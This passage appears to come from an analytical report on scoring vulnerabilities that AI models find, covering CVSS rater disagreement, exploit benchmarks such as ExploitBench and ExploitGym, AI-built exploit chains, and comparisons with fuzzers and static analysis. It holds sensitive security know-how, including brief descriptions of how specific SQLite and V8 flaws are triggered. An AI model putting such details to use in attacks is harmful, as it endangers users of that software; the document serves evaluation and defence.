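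Version 4.0, released on 1 November 2023 according to the NVD, abandons the equation. FIRST (2023) sorted some 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and based the scores on the resulting order. The new version also removes Scope. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that raters now record losses to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, and that a new Attack Requirements metric takes over part of the old Attack Complexity. The origin of the scores is clearer than before, but the top of the scale is even more crowded. The remote crash now gets 8.7 and the remote takeover 9.3, a ratio of less than 1.1.

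### How far raters agree

The experts in Mell's test started from finished sets of answers, so they could not disagree about what the answers should be. In practice, raters disagree a good deal. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it, and asked each to rate four flaws under version 3.1. The survey concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced raters had called troublesome.

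One of the flaws was in Adobe Acrobat and let a malicious PDF take over the reader's machine. About 60% of raters called this a local attack, which is the official answer, and 40% called it a network attack, since the PDF usually arrives by email or from a website. Another was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that runs in every visitor's browser. The official guidance counts visiting the page as user interaction, and 58% of raters agreed. Agreement among the raters was 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One participant said that asking ten people about scope would get you "10 coin tosses", and raters split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws used to test it.

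These disputes change the score. Suppose the cross-site scripting flaw needs no login and exposes or alters only a little data. The formula gives it 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 or 7.2, which is medium or high, depending on the answers for User Interaction and Scope. Attack Complexity matters even more for the remote takeover, whose score drops from 9.8 to 8.1 if the rater calls the attack complex. Anthropic's dashboard describes the FreeBSD overflow as remote code execution without a login but labels it "high" rather than "critical", perhaps because someone gave a milder answer to one question.

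Nine months later, 59 of the participants each re-rated two flaws, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed level. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, but raters who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate. Around 30% of the sample had never read those documents.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and two of the four that people re-rated involved missing precautions rather than real vulnerabilities. Raters at work can also ask a colleague, and most of those surveyed said that co-workers always or often reviewed their scores. Raters therefore probably disagree less over ordinary flaws, but the disagreement is still unlikely to be small. In an earlier survey of 384 people, which used version 2 of CVSS, Holm and Afridi chose most of the flaws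 at random. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the ratings in that survey differed in severity level from the NVD's.

Some raters also decide on a score first and then choose the answers that produce it. One of Wunder's participants thought that a flaw deserved a low score and got one by "arbitrarily selecting" a physical attack vector. An AI developer rating vulnerabilities found by its own model could do the same, which is a reason to publish the eight answers along with the score.

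### Ratings of flaws that AI found

The main evidence on how well a model rates the severity of its own finds comes from Carlini and colleagues. Anthropic's contractors manually reviewed 198 vulnerability reports. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of the reports and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if that accuracy held for the unreviewed findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

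The 89% match between the contractors' ratings and Claude's is surprisingly high, given that Wunder's raters repeated their own earlier rating only 57% of the time. This is perhaps partly because Anthropic's flaws were easier to rate, since most were memory errors confirmed by a crash. The contractors may also have seen Claude's rating first, though Carlini and colleagues don't say. A reviewer who reads "critical" at the top of a report and changes it only if it seems clearly wrong will agree with the model more often than one who rates the flaw without seeing the label. Hiding the label would only partly solve this, because the model's description of what an attacker could do would still influence the reviewer. A stricter test would give two contractors the code and the crashing input without the model's write-up. The rate at which they agreed with each other would show how much agreement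 to expect between a contractor and the model.

Agreement also depends on the mix of flaws. Anthropic sends its contractors mainly the findings that look most severe, which leaves few levels to disagree about. If Claude and the contractors each rated 80% of the flaws high and 20% critical at random, they would still match exactly 68% of the time, and every pair of ratings would be within one level. The 98% could therefore mean very little. Carlini and colleagues don't break down the 198 by level, but the Anthropic dashboard of 2 November suggests that the range is narrow. In the nine latest entries that show ratings, Claude and the outside firm both chose "high" every time.

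Agreement with contractors also doesn't guarantee agreement with maintainers. Curl's maintainers, who knew how people use curl, accepted only five of the scanner's 45 reports in November, so at most 11% of the severity levels matched. Most of the mismatches were small, since the scanner had rated all but one of the flaws at the lowest level and the maintainers thought that most fell just short of it.

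A much larger set of ratings comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. "High" means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. "Moderate" flaws would be rated high if they didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps, and "low" flaws are annoying but nearly harmless, such as a safe crash. The absence of critical ratings does not show how bad the worst bugs were, because Mozilla reserves that rating for flaws that are already public or under attack.

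Mozilla generally rates these bugs by their symptoms, without trying to exploit them. If AddressSanitizer reports that Firefox used freed memory or accessed memory out of bounds, Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit the error with enough effort. This makes sense for a defender, who risks more by dismissing a dangerous bug than by fixing a harmless one, and it leaves engineers more time to find and fix bugs. As a result, the 180 are bugs of a dangerous kind, but nobody knows how many of them would help an attacker. Mozilla notes that one such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, which confines each website's code to a restricted process called a sandbox. Some of the published reports describe escapes from the sandbox, but these require the attacker to have already taken over the sandboxed process through another flaw.

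The Firefox bugs also show how adding up CVSS scores from public records can mislead. Mozilla grouped its internally reported bugs for that release under three CVE identifiers, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, including some it found by other means. With one score per CVE, the three records could add at most 30 points to the total, the same as four remote crashes in a project that gives every bug its own identifier.

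### Exploitation forecasts, lists of exploited flaws, and prices

Severity ratings are also a poor guide to which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* reports no correlation between the scores and exploitation in the wild. Two widely used alternatives are based on attackers' behaviour.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model trained on past exploitation attempts, using facts such as the product affected, the age of the flaw and whether exploit code is public. The estimates change daily and help a system owner with 500 unpatched flaws decide which to fix this week. But EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, so a newly found flaw that is still private has no estimate. Once the flaw is public, its estimate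 can rise because someone else has posted exploit code, which is unrelated to how hard the flaw was to find.

Some lists record flaws that attackers have already exploited. The best known is the catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds a flaw when there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear step that owners can take in response. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the absence of a flaw found by AI is weak evidence about its severity, because even a dangerous flaw can stay off the list if it is fixed quickly.

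Prices can apply to newly found flaws, and they vary much more than CVSS scores do. Companies pay bounties for reported flaws, and Google alone paid more than $17 million in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. A bounty buys a report good enough to act on, whereas brokers pay far more per item for a working exploit. Putting both prices on one scale would mix up the value of a flaw with the value of the work of turning it into an exploit.

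In Pesoli and colleagues' model, an item's price depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity, the legal risk and the available substitutes. The finder's skill affects the price only indirectly, through scarcity. A flaw that is easy to find in a phone used by a billion people may therefore sell for more than one that takes great skill to find in a server that few companies run. If AI models made iPhone exploits plentiful, each exploit would probably sell for less, and a score based on current prices could fall while the models became more dangerous.

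CVSS is a limited measure of a finder's skill because FIRST built it to describe flaws. Jerry Gamblin, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that most complaints about CVSS come from people who treat it as a complete solution and misunderstand what it was designed for. FIRST built EPSS to help owners choose what to patch, and CISA's list serves the same purpose. Buyers set prices to persuade sellers to sell. None of these scales includes how well hidden a flaw was or how many attempts the search took, and a measure of skill would need both.

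### One set of bugs under four sets of weights

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Four models search the same collection of software and find 21 flaws between them:

- Model A finds 12 minor crashes in a document viewer, each with a CVSS score of 3.3.
- Model B finds six ways to crash a mail server remotely, at 7.5 each.
- Model C finds two remote takeovers, at 9.8 each, of a photo server that hardly anybody runs.
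- Model D finds one flaw in a popular messaging app and writes a working exploit for it. The exploit takes over the phone when the user opens a picture, and the flaw scores 8.8.

Equal weighting gives each flaw one point, and CVSS weighting adds up the base scores. The steep weights multiply by ten at each severity level, so a low-severity flaw gets 1 point, a medium one 10, a high one 100 and a critical one 1,000. The price weights assume that buyers would pay $100 for each viewer crash, $2,000 for each mail-server crash, $250 for each photo-server takeover and $300,000 for the messaging exploit.

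| Model | Equal weights | CVSS weights | Steep weights | Price weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 minor crashes | 12 | 39.6 | 12 | $1,200 |
| B: 6 remote crashes | 6 | 45.0 | 600 | $12,000 |
| C: 2 takeovers, obscure server | 2 | 19.6 | 2,000 | $500 |
| D: 1 takeover, popular app | 1 | 8.8 | 100 | $300,000 |

Each model ranks first under one set of weights. Model C ranks first under steep weights but last under price weights, because a CVSS base score does not reflect how many people use the software. Model D ranks last under equal and CVSS weights, even though its exploit is the one a spy agency would want.

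Giving severe finds more weight seems the natural remedy for a scale that is too flat. Stanford researchers also gave severe finds extra points when they tested AI agents against professional penetration testers. The size of the weights can change which model ranks first. If each severity level is worth less than 1.4 times the one below, Model A ranks first. Between 1.4 and 3 times, Model B does, and above 3 times, Model C does. The four models' results give no reason to prefer one multiplier over another, so a developer that chooses the multiplier after seeing the results can choose which model ranks first.

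## Severity shown by crashes and working exploits

A severity rating is a judgement about what an attacker could do with a flaw. Testers can instead have a model attack the software and check automatically how far it gets, which can show that a rating was wrong. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a security model released in November 2026, showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

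### Anthropic's five-tier crash ladder

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a tester can feed data into the code. Each model gets one run at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produces from tier 1 to tier 5. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is what Carlini and colleagues call a complete control flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program executes next.

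Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two Claude models that preceded Mythos Preview, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many crashes as either older model, or three to four times as many if the older models' tier 1 figures already include the runs that went on to tier 2. It also achieved ten tier 5 hijacks, while Opus 4.6 achieved none. If the two models had been equally good at reaching that tier, the chance of all ten successes going to Mythos Preview would be about 1 in 1,000. The size of the gap at tier 5 is less certain, because a model that averages three hijacks per 7,000 runs would still get none about 5% of the time.

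A single score across the tiers again depends on their weights. If each tier counts ten times as much as the one below, Mythos Preview's ten hijacks alone score about 80 times as much as everything Opus 4.6 produced.

This test counts the runs that found nothing, which the campaign records leave out. Mythos Preview took control of the software in about one run in 700, and that software was fully patched and had already been searched by fuzzers. Each entry point gets only one run, so luck affects any single result, and a run that finds several flaws is scored only on its worst crash.

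The ladder measures control over a program, which is not quite the same as harm. The OpenBSD flaw would rank at the bottom because it only crashes the machine, even though the crash takes a whole server offline. Like CVSS, the ladder does not account for how many people use the software.

### How ExploitBench and ExploitGym grade an exploit

Two public benchmarks grade exploits in more detail. Both give every model the same known flaws, so they test exploitation without discovery. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how each benchmark decides whether an attack has worked.

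ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. A program, rather than a person or language model, then checks the model's exploit for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers that end with running any code the attacker chooses. For the lower tiers, it runs the attack on both the vulnerable build and the patched one. If the two behave differently, the attack depends on the flaw. For the higher tiers, it sets challenges that the exploit can pass only if it has the capability being tested. It repeats these challenges with memory laid out differently each time, so that a model cannot pass by reusing an address that worked once.

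In May 2026 Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model achieved it on any when all used the standard scaffold. Every model could reach or trigger the flaws, so a test that stopped at crashes would have shown little difference between them. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group, says early comparisons between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hid a large gap in exploitation because scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum.

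ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions, contains 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and OSS-Fuzz projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must run code with privileges that the target should never grant, then use them to retrieve a freshly generated secret string, called a flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the model broke in but not which flaw it used, so a second model judges whether the attack used the intended one.

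Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 captured 36, 15 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore about sixfold on all flags and tenfold on those captured through the intended flaw. The count of all flags is better for judging how dangerous the model is, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, while the intended-flaw count is better for judging the severity of a particular flaw.

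Scores have risen quickly since then. The figures below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, except those for GPT-6 Cyber, which Bot Mutiny reports. The last column gives results on a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from 20 V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | ExploitBench, new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | – | 48.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
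| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to the older flaws might have affected the results, so it built a new version with 20 new flaws, on which Astra scored 39%. The drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because some of the new flaws may not allow code execution at all. While attacking them, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, so a successful attack doesn't always use the flaw the tester chose.

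### Tests with defences switched off

Real software has defences that make flaws harder to exploit, such as canaries and random memory layouts, and testers often remove some of them. Anthropic's Firefox test gave each model five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that the test had removed Firefox's sandbox and other protections. ExploitGym's standard runs also switch defences off.

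A success under these conditions shows that the model can complete one stage of an attack. It overstates the flaw's severity if the missing defences would have stopped the attack, as such defences did when Mythos Preview tried to exploit the Linux kernel over the network.

ExploitBench tests models against targets that Epoch AI describes as default release builds, with their defences (canaries, random memory locations and V8's own sandbox) all active. In the May results, several models gained some control inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. If the testers had removed the sandbox, some of the other models' partial exploits might have counted as complete, and the gap between those models and Mythos Preview would have looked smaller.

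Testing with defences switched off still lets AI developers see a model's skill growing before it can defeat a real target. But a score of 40% with defences off is a very different result from 40% with them on, and headline figures are rarely published with that detail.

Severity depends on the attacker's starting access as much as on the defences. Mythos Preview gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, which companies use to run automated workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker must already hold a privileged internal credential. An exploit test that supplied this credential would probably have succeeded and appeared to confirm the model's rating. The flaw is one of 27 published CVEs in figures from the security company Echo, reported by Help Net Security. Mythos Preview had rated eight of the 27 critical, and reviewers upheld only one of those ratings.

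The security firm Irregular tries to make its FrontierCyber test realistic by setting objectives against real software and hardware, without planting flaws or prescribing a route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Results like these are better evidence of what an attacker could achieve with the model than of how severe any one flaw is, because the model chooses its own route.

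### When a model fails to exploit a flaw

Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the Firefox test, but its attempts to exploit them would have made them seem nearly harmless. Mythos Preview then started from those flaws and succeeded in 72% of its attempts. Because the flaws were the same, the whole change in apparent severity came from the attacker's skill.

The result of an exploit test depends on both the flaw and the attacker's skill. Testers can compare models by giving them the same flaws, as ExploitBench does, or compare flaws by giving them all to the same model. If each model tries to exploit only the flaws it found, a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them will seem to find only trivial ones. A fairer way to score discovery would be to have the strongest available model try to exploit every model's finds, though the results would still go out of date as models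 improved.

Limits on time and effort can also make flaws look harmless. ExploitBench allows a model 300 turns, and OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% on the new flaws to this limit. The model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

Experts can underestimate a flaw too. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had once discussed a way to exploit a particular V8 flaw with the developer of an existing exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the plan. Its exploit worked almost every time, whereas the public ones depended on chance. Cheng and colleagues note that this reliability matters to buyers and sellers of exploits because an attacker may get only one try. A test that records only a single success would give both kinds of exploit the same grade.

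Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 with the same research scaffold. The failed attempts leave the other 776 unresolved, because some may be impossible to exploit and others may only need a better model.

### Flaws that never cause a crash

A crash ladder also gives no credit for logic and authorisation flaws, which rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A flaw that let one customer of an online shop read every other customer's invoices would score nothing on the five-tier ladder.

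Testing for such flaws automatically requires defining in advance what counts as a break-in. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes 100 purpose-built web targets, which models attack without seeing the source code. Each target has four stages and counts as solved only if the model proves all four. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 targets solved, one more than xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

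Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, allow a more direct measure of severity because a tester can count the money a model steals in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. The total depends heavily on how much money each contract holds, so one rich contract can decide the ranking. Most software holds no money, so a tester would have to estimate the dollar cost of a leaked medical record or a day without email.

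### Several flaws in one attack

Every method so far grades each flaw separately, but attackers often need several flaws at once. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attack chains that an unreleased research model built. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes what each chain achieves and requires.

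| Target | What the attacker can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Run code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user visits one web page |
| Safari | Read the user's data on other sites, such as email | The user visits one web page |
| Android | Copy data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone in hand |
| Windows | Crash a server and keep it down | The server answers HTTP/3 requests |
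| Linux | Run any command with full privileges, without a login | The server accepts multipath TCP connections |

The Chrome attack needed four flaws, each giving the attacker something the next required. One only let the attacker read memory, which does no visible damage, but the attack would have failed without it. Four separate ratings do not show that together the flaws let a web page take over the computer.

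However, Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws to Google that were fixed by the October release, and all of them were rated high or critical. Other software provides clearer examples of small flaws combining into serious ones. The OpenBSD crash depends on two mistakes. The first is typically harmless, and the second is in code that normal traffic cannot reach, but the first mistake makes that code reachable. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own and open-source code repositories and found that the model could combine low-severity flaws into more serious exploits, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*.

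Scoring flaws one at a time with CVSS can understate the severity of an attack that combines them. Suppose one browser flaw lets a web page read a little memory and scores 4.3. Another corrupts memory, but it does limited damage and is hard to exploit without knowing the memory layout, so it scores 5.0. Both scores are medium. If the first flaw reveals the layout needed to exploit the second, a web page can use both to take over the browser, and that attack scores 8.8, which is high. If points increase tenfold with each severity level, so that a medium flaw earns 10 and a high one earns 100, the two flaws earn 20 points separately and 100 as one attack.

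Scoring the whole attack leaves open how to divide the credit among its flaws. Giving each of the four Chrome flaws the full value of the takeover would count one attack four times. Dividing the value equally would suggest that fixing one flaw removes a quarter of the danger, when fixing any one of them breaks that chain. A flaw's importance also depends on which others the attacker has. Anthropic's 62 Chrome flaws included 13 sandbox escapes, so an attacker who held them all and lost one to a patch might switch to another, but the same escape could be indispensable to an attacker who had no other.

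## Experiments on whether fuzzers or static analysis would have found the same bug

To test directly whether a fuzzer or static analyser would have found a bug that an AI discovered, testers run the tool on the same version of the software and see whether it finds the bug.

### Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite

The first public experiment of this kind dates from 2024, after Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine that many phones and browsers contain. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

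The researchers gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. It found the bug in a function that handles queries on `generate_series`, an extension that produces lists of numbers. SQLite normally numbers columns from zero, but it uses −1 for the row identifier. The function didn't allow for −1. It subtracted 1 and used the result, −2, as a position in an array, so it wrote to memory before the start of the array. A one-line query for the row with identifier 1 triggers the error.

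Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw, despite its short trigger, because of the harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The harness on OSS-Fuzz left out `generate_series`, and a second harness contained an older version of the function, without the mistake, so neither could have found the flaw however long it ran. A third setup did cover the right program, SQLite's command-line shell, but few people seem to have used it. The flaw's survival is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it was for a fuzzer to find.

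For the third setup, the researchers followed SQLite's own fuzzing instructions, checked that the starting inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, and ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. They also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding those keywords to the dictionary AFL uses when it changes inputs. They concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from something very close to the crashing query. AFL favors inputs that reach new code, but reaching new code seemed to be a poor guide to getting closer to that query.

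AFL was also a weak baseline. It changes inputs with no knowledge of SQL, so SQLite rejects most of them as invalid. Project Zero acknowledged this and thought at the time that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as its agent, but the replay didn't include one.

### What 150 hours without a find rules out

Suppose a fuzzer finds a flaw at a constant rate, once every *m* CPU-hours on average. The chance that it finds nothing in *t* CPU-hours is then e^(−t/m). With *t* = 150 and *m* = 50, that is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the SQLite result rules out only average discovery times below about 50 CPU-hours at 95% confidence. If the average were 150 CPU-hours, 37% of such replays would find nothing, and if it were 500, 74% would.

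A single processor core can run 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing in about six days, while continuous fuzzing services run for years. A service that gave SQLite just one core would fuzz it for 8,760 CPU-hours in a year, 58 times as long as the replay. If a flaw took 1,000 CPU-hours to find on average, the replay would miss it 86% of the time, but that single core would almost certainly find it within the year. The researchers would have needed to fuzz for about 26,000 CPU-hours without finding the flaw to rule out an average discovery time of less than a core-year.

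The constant rate is a guess. A fuzzer may find bugs faster as it collects useful inputs, or more slowly once it has tried everything its starting inputs lead to. Project Zero suspected that AFL had reached that point on SQLite, where it had found many bugs in 2015. If so, AFL might find nothing even after 26,000 hours, and a different fuzzer might find the bug in a day.

A score should record the two results separately. The OSS-Fuzz harness certainly couldn't reach the flaw, but someone could have fixed that by editing the harness. The evidence that AFL has trouble finding the flaw even when pointed at the right code is much weaker.

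### Fuzzers that nobody had pointed at the code

Fuzzers often miss bugs because they lack a suitable harness. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), a system called HarnessAgent used a language model to write harnesses for up to 300 security-relevant functions per project, then spent an hour fuzzing with each harness that compiled. It found several heap overflows, in projects including exiv2, lcms and libssh. An hour is very little fuzzing, so these bugs were easy for a fuzzer to find once it had a harness for the right function. Some of the other crashes were false alarms, because the model's harness had misused the library.

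*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which its AI system found an overflow in a Unicode library. The library's OSS-Fuzz harness called the standard conversion function, which always allocates enough space for its output. The overflow was in a variant that lets the caller supply the space. The AI judged the variant risky, wrote a harness that supplied very little space, and confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes. Its main contribution was deciding where to look, which could have been tested by running an ordinary fuzzer with the new harness, but the paper reports no such run.

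The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, accidentally led to something close to that test. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source software without human help and found 18 previously unknown flaws. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, reports that OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the competition's bugs, which the affected project hadn't yet fixed. Some projects fixed other bugs before the reports reached them. OpenSSF thinks this is probably because the teams had sent those projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs again. If so, an ordinary fuzzer could find those flaws once it had the right harness.

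Some campaigns choose software that nobody fuzzes. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects, using simple code-pattern detectors to pick out functions and a small language model to rank them. Stronger models and human reviewers then checked the leads and confirmed 187 memory errors. The last rounds focused on projects outside OSS-Fuzz. Of the 1,278 projects the team looked up, six were enrolled in it. The campaign produced no leads in OpenSSL, an encryption library that others fuzz heavily. Nobody knows how many of the 187 errors a fuzzer would have found, because OSS-Fuzz had never run on most of these projects.

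But reaching the faulty code doesn't always trigger the bug. In *AIJon*, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how often a fuzzer reached each known flaw in the Magma benchmark. It reached one flaw about four million times before an input triggered it. This limits what we can learn from studies that compare tools by how much code they reach. For example, *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) gave OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers and tests written by a language model three hours each. The model's tests reached more code in most of the libraries, but that doesn't show that the fuzzers would have missed any particular bug.

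### Logic flaws in V8

Some flaws give a fuzzer no feedback to guide it, even when it is running the right code. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) looked for such flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Despite its name, their system, AFuzz, works more like a human auditor than a fuzzer. It gives an AI agent (Claude Opus 4.6) the report of an old V8 bug. The agent works out the root cause, looks for other places that might share it, and writes test programs to check each idea. In about a month, AFuzz worked through some 750 old bugs and found 40 more, three of which others had already reported. V8's developers have fixed 28, and Google paid $35,000 in bounties for four.

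One of the four shows why a fuzzer would struggle. A V8 compiler stores the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, which hold values up to 65,535. The agent wrote a program with two jump tables of 33,000 entries each, all leading to the same point, and the compiler records the resulting 66,000 inputs as 464. Later steps use the smaller number and access memory out of bounds. A fuzzer that lengthened the tables from 300 entries to 30,000 would run largely the same code each time, so nothing would indicate that it was getting closer. The old bug that prompted the search was in a different compiler and was triggered by a JavaScript function with too many local variables, so no small change to that trigger would produce the new one.

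Other bugs on the list make V8 give a wrong answer without crashing, so a fuzzer that only detects crashes would also miss them. Park and Yun argue that static analysis would work poorly too, because a rule loose enough to match the same mistake in two different compilers would also match a lot of harmless code.

The control was a 72-hour run on V8 of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. It found no bugs and reached 17.85% of the code. This is weak evidence because AFuzz ran for about ten times as long and, by the same arithmetic as for SQLite, finding nothing in 72 hours rules out only an average rate above one bug per 24 hours.

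Stronger evidence comes from Google's own fuzzers, which run continuously on V8 and had missed nearly all of the 40 bugs. They had found one of the three duplicates, a day before AFuzz's report. But nobody can tell how many of the others they would have found a month or a year later, because fuzzers can't find a bug once it has been fixed. To find out, someone would have to keep fuzzing the old version.

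Like fuzzers, the AI system AFuzz can miss a bug in one run that it finds in another. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found and ran it five more times on the old bug that had led to each one. The best version found 15 of the 21 again at least once, but succeeded in only 32 of the 105 runs. So a fuzzer that misses a bug in a single run may be no less reliable than the AI that found it.

### VulnBench 2.0

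Snyk, which sells the static analyser Snyk Code, compared it with eight AI configurations on 20 web applications containing 108 known flaws (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*). Snyk Code found 89 of the flaws. The best AI configuration, Claude Opus 5 using Claude Code's built-in security review, found 85.

| | Snyk Code found it | Snyk Code missed it |
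|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5 found it** | 73 | 12 |
| **Opus 5 missed it** | 16 | 7 |

The AI and Snyk Code together found 101 flaws. If the applications' owners had already run Snyk Code and acted on the results, the AI's counterfactual impact would have been 12 additional flaws, 14% of the flaws it found.

These numbers depend on a strict matching rule. A tool gets credit only if it reports the right type of flaw and locates it to within two lines of code. For most of the flaws, it must identify both the source, where the attacker's data enters, and the sink, the dangerous operation that the data reaches. One report can count for only one flaw. The rule hardly affects Snyk Code's score, but it greatly lowers the score of OpenAI's Codex Security, which often points to the start of the right function instead of the dangerous line. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security identified the right file for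 80 flaws but the right lines for only 34. A developer who opened the function would probably have spotted many of the other 46.

Tal and colleagues also tested whether either tool was better overall, using only the 28 flaws that one tool found and the other missed. Snyk Code found 16 of these and the AI found the other 12. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 57% of the time, so the study doesn't show which is better. This doesn't cast doubt on the AI's 12, since two equally good tools can still find different flaws. The 12 are less certain because each AI configuration ran only once on each application, whereas Snyk Code gave identical results in three runs.

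Seven of the 12 involved data passing between files, and three were failures to check who may change or see what. Many of the AI's 16 misses had more to do with its instructions than its ability. Claude Code's review instructions have the model ignore one class of flaw and report two others only when it is extremely confident. In a later run on 19 of the applications, the researchers replaced those instructions with a general audit prompt, and the number of flaws found rose from 83 to 93. Most of the improvement was in flaws that Snyk Code also caught, and only 11 of the 93 were flaws it had missed.

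The AI configurations also found real flaws that weren't among the 108. The researchers examined 15 reports that several AI tools had made and Snyk Code hadn't. Seven were new flaws of the types that the benchmark covers, and the researchers reproduced all seven in the running applications. In most of them, data passed through an outside library or from the server into the user's browser, and static analysers often fail to trace data along these paths. The seven can't be added to the 12 to recalculate the percentage, because the researchers examined only reports that Snyk Code hadn't made.

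All the authors work for Snyk. They planted many of the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may have made those flaws easier for similar models to recognise. Some of the planting prompts included examples from a Snyk database, which may have helped Snyk Code. Five of the applications had appeared in Snyk's product demonstrations. Excluding those five makes little difference, as the AI's additional finds are then 9 out of 72, or about 13%.

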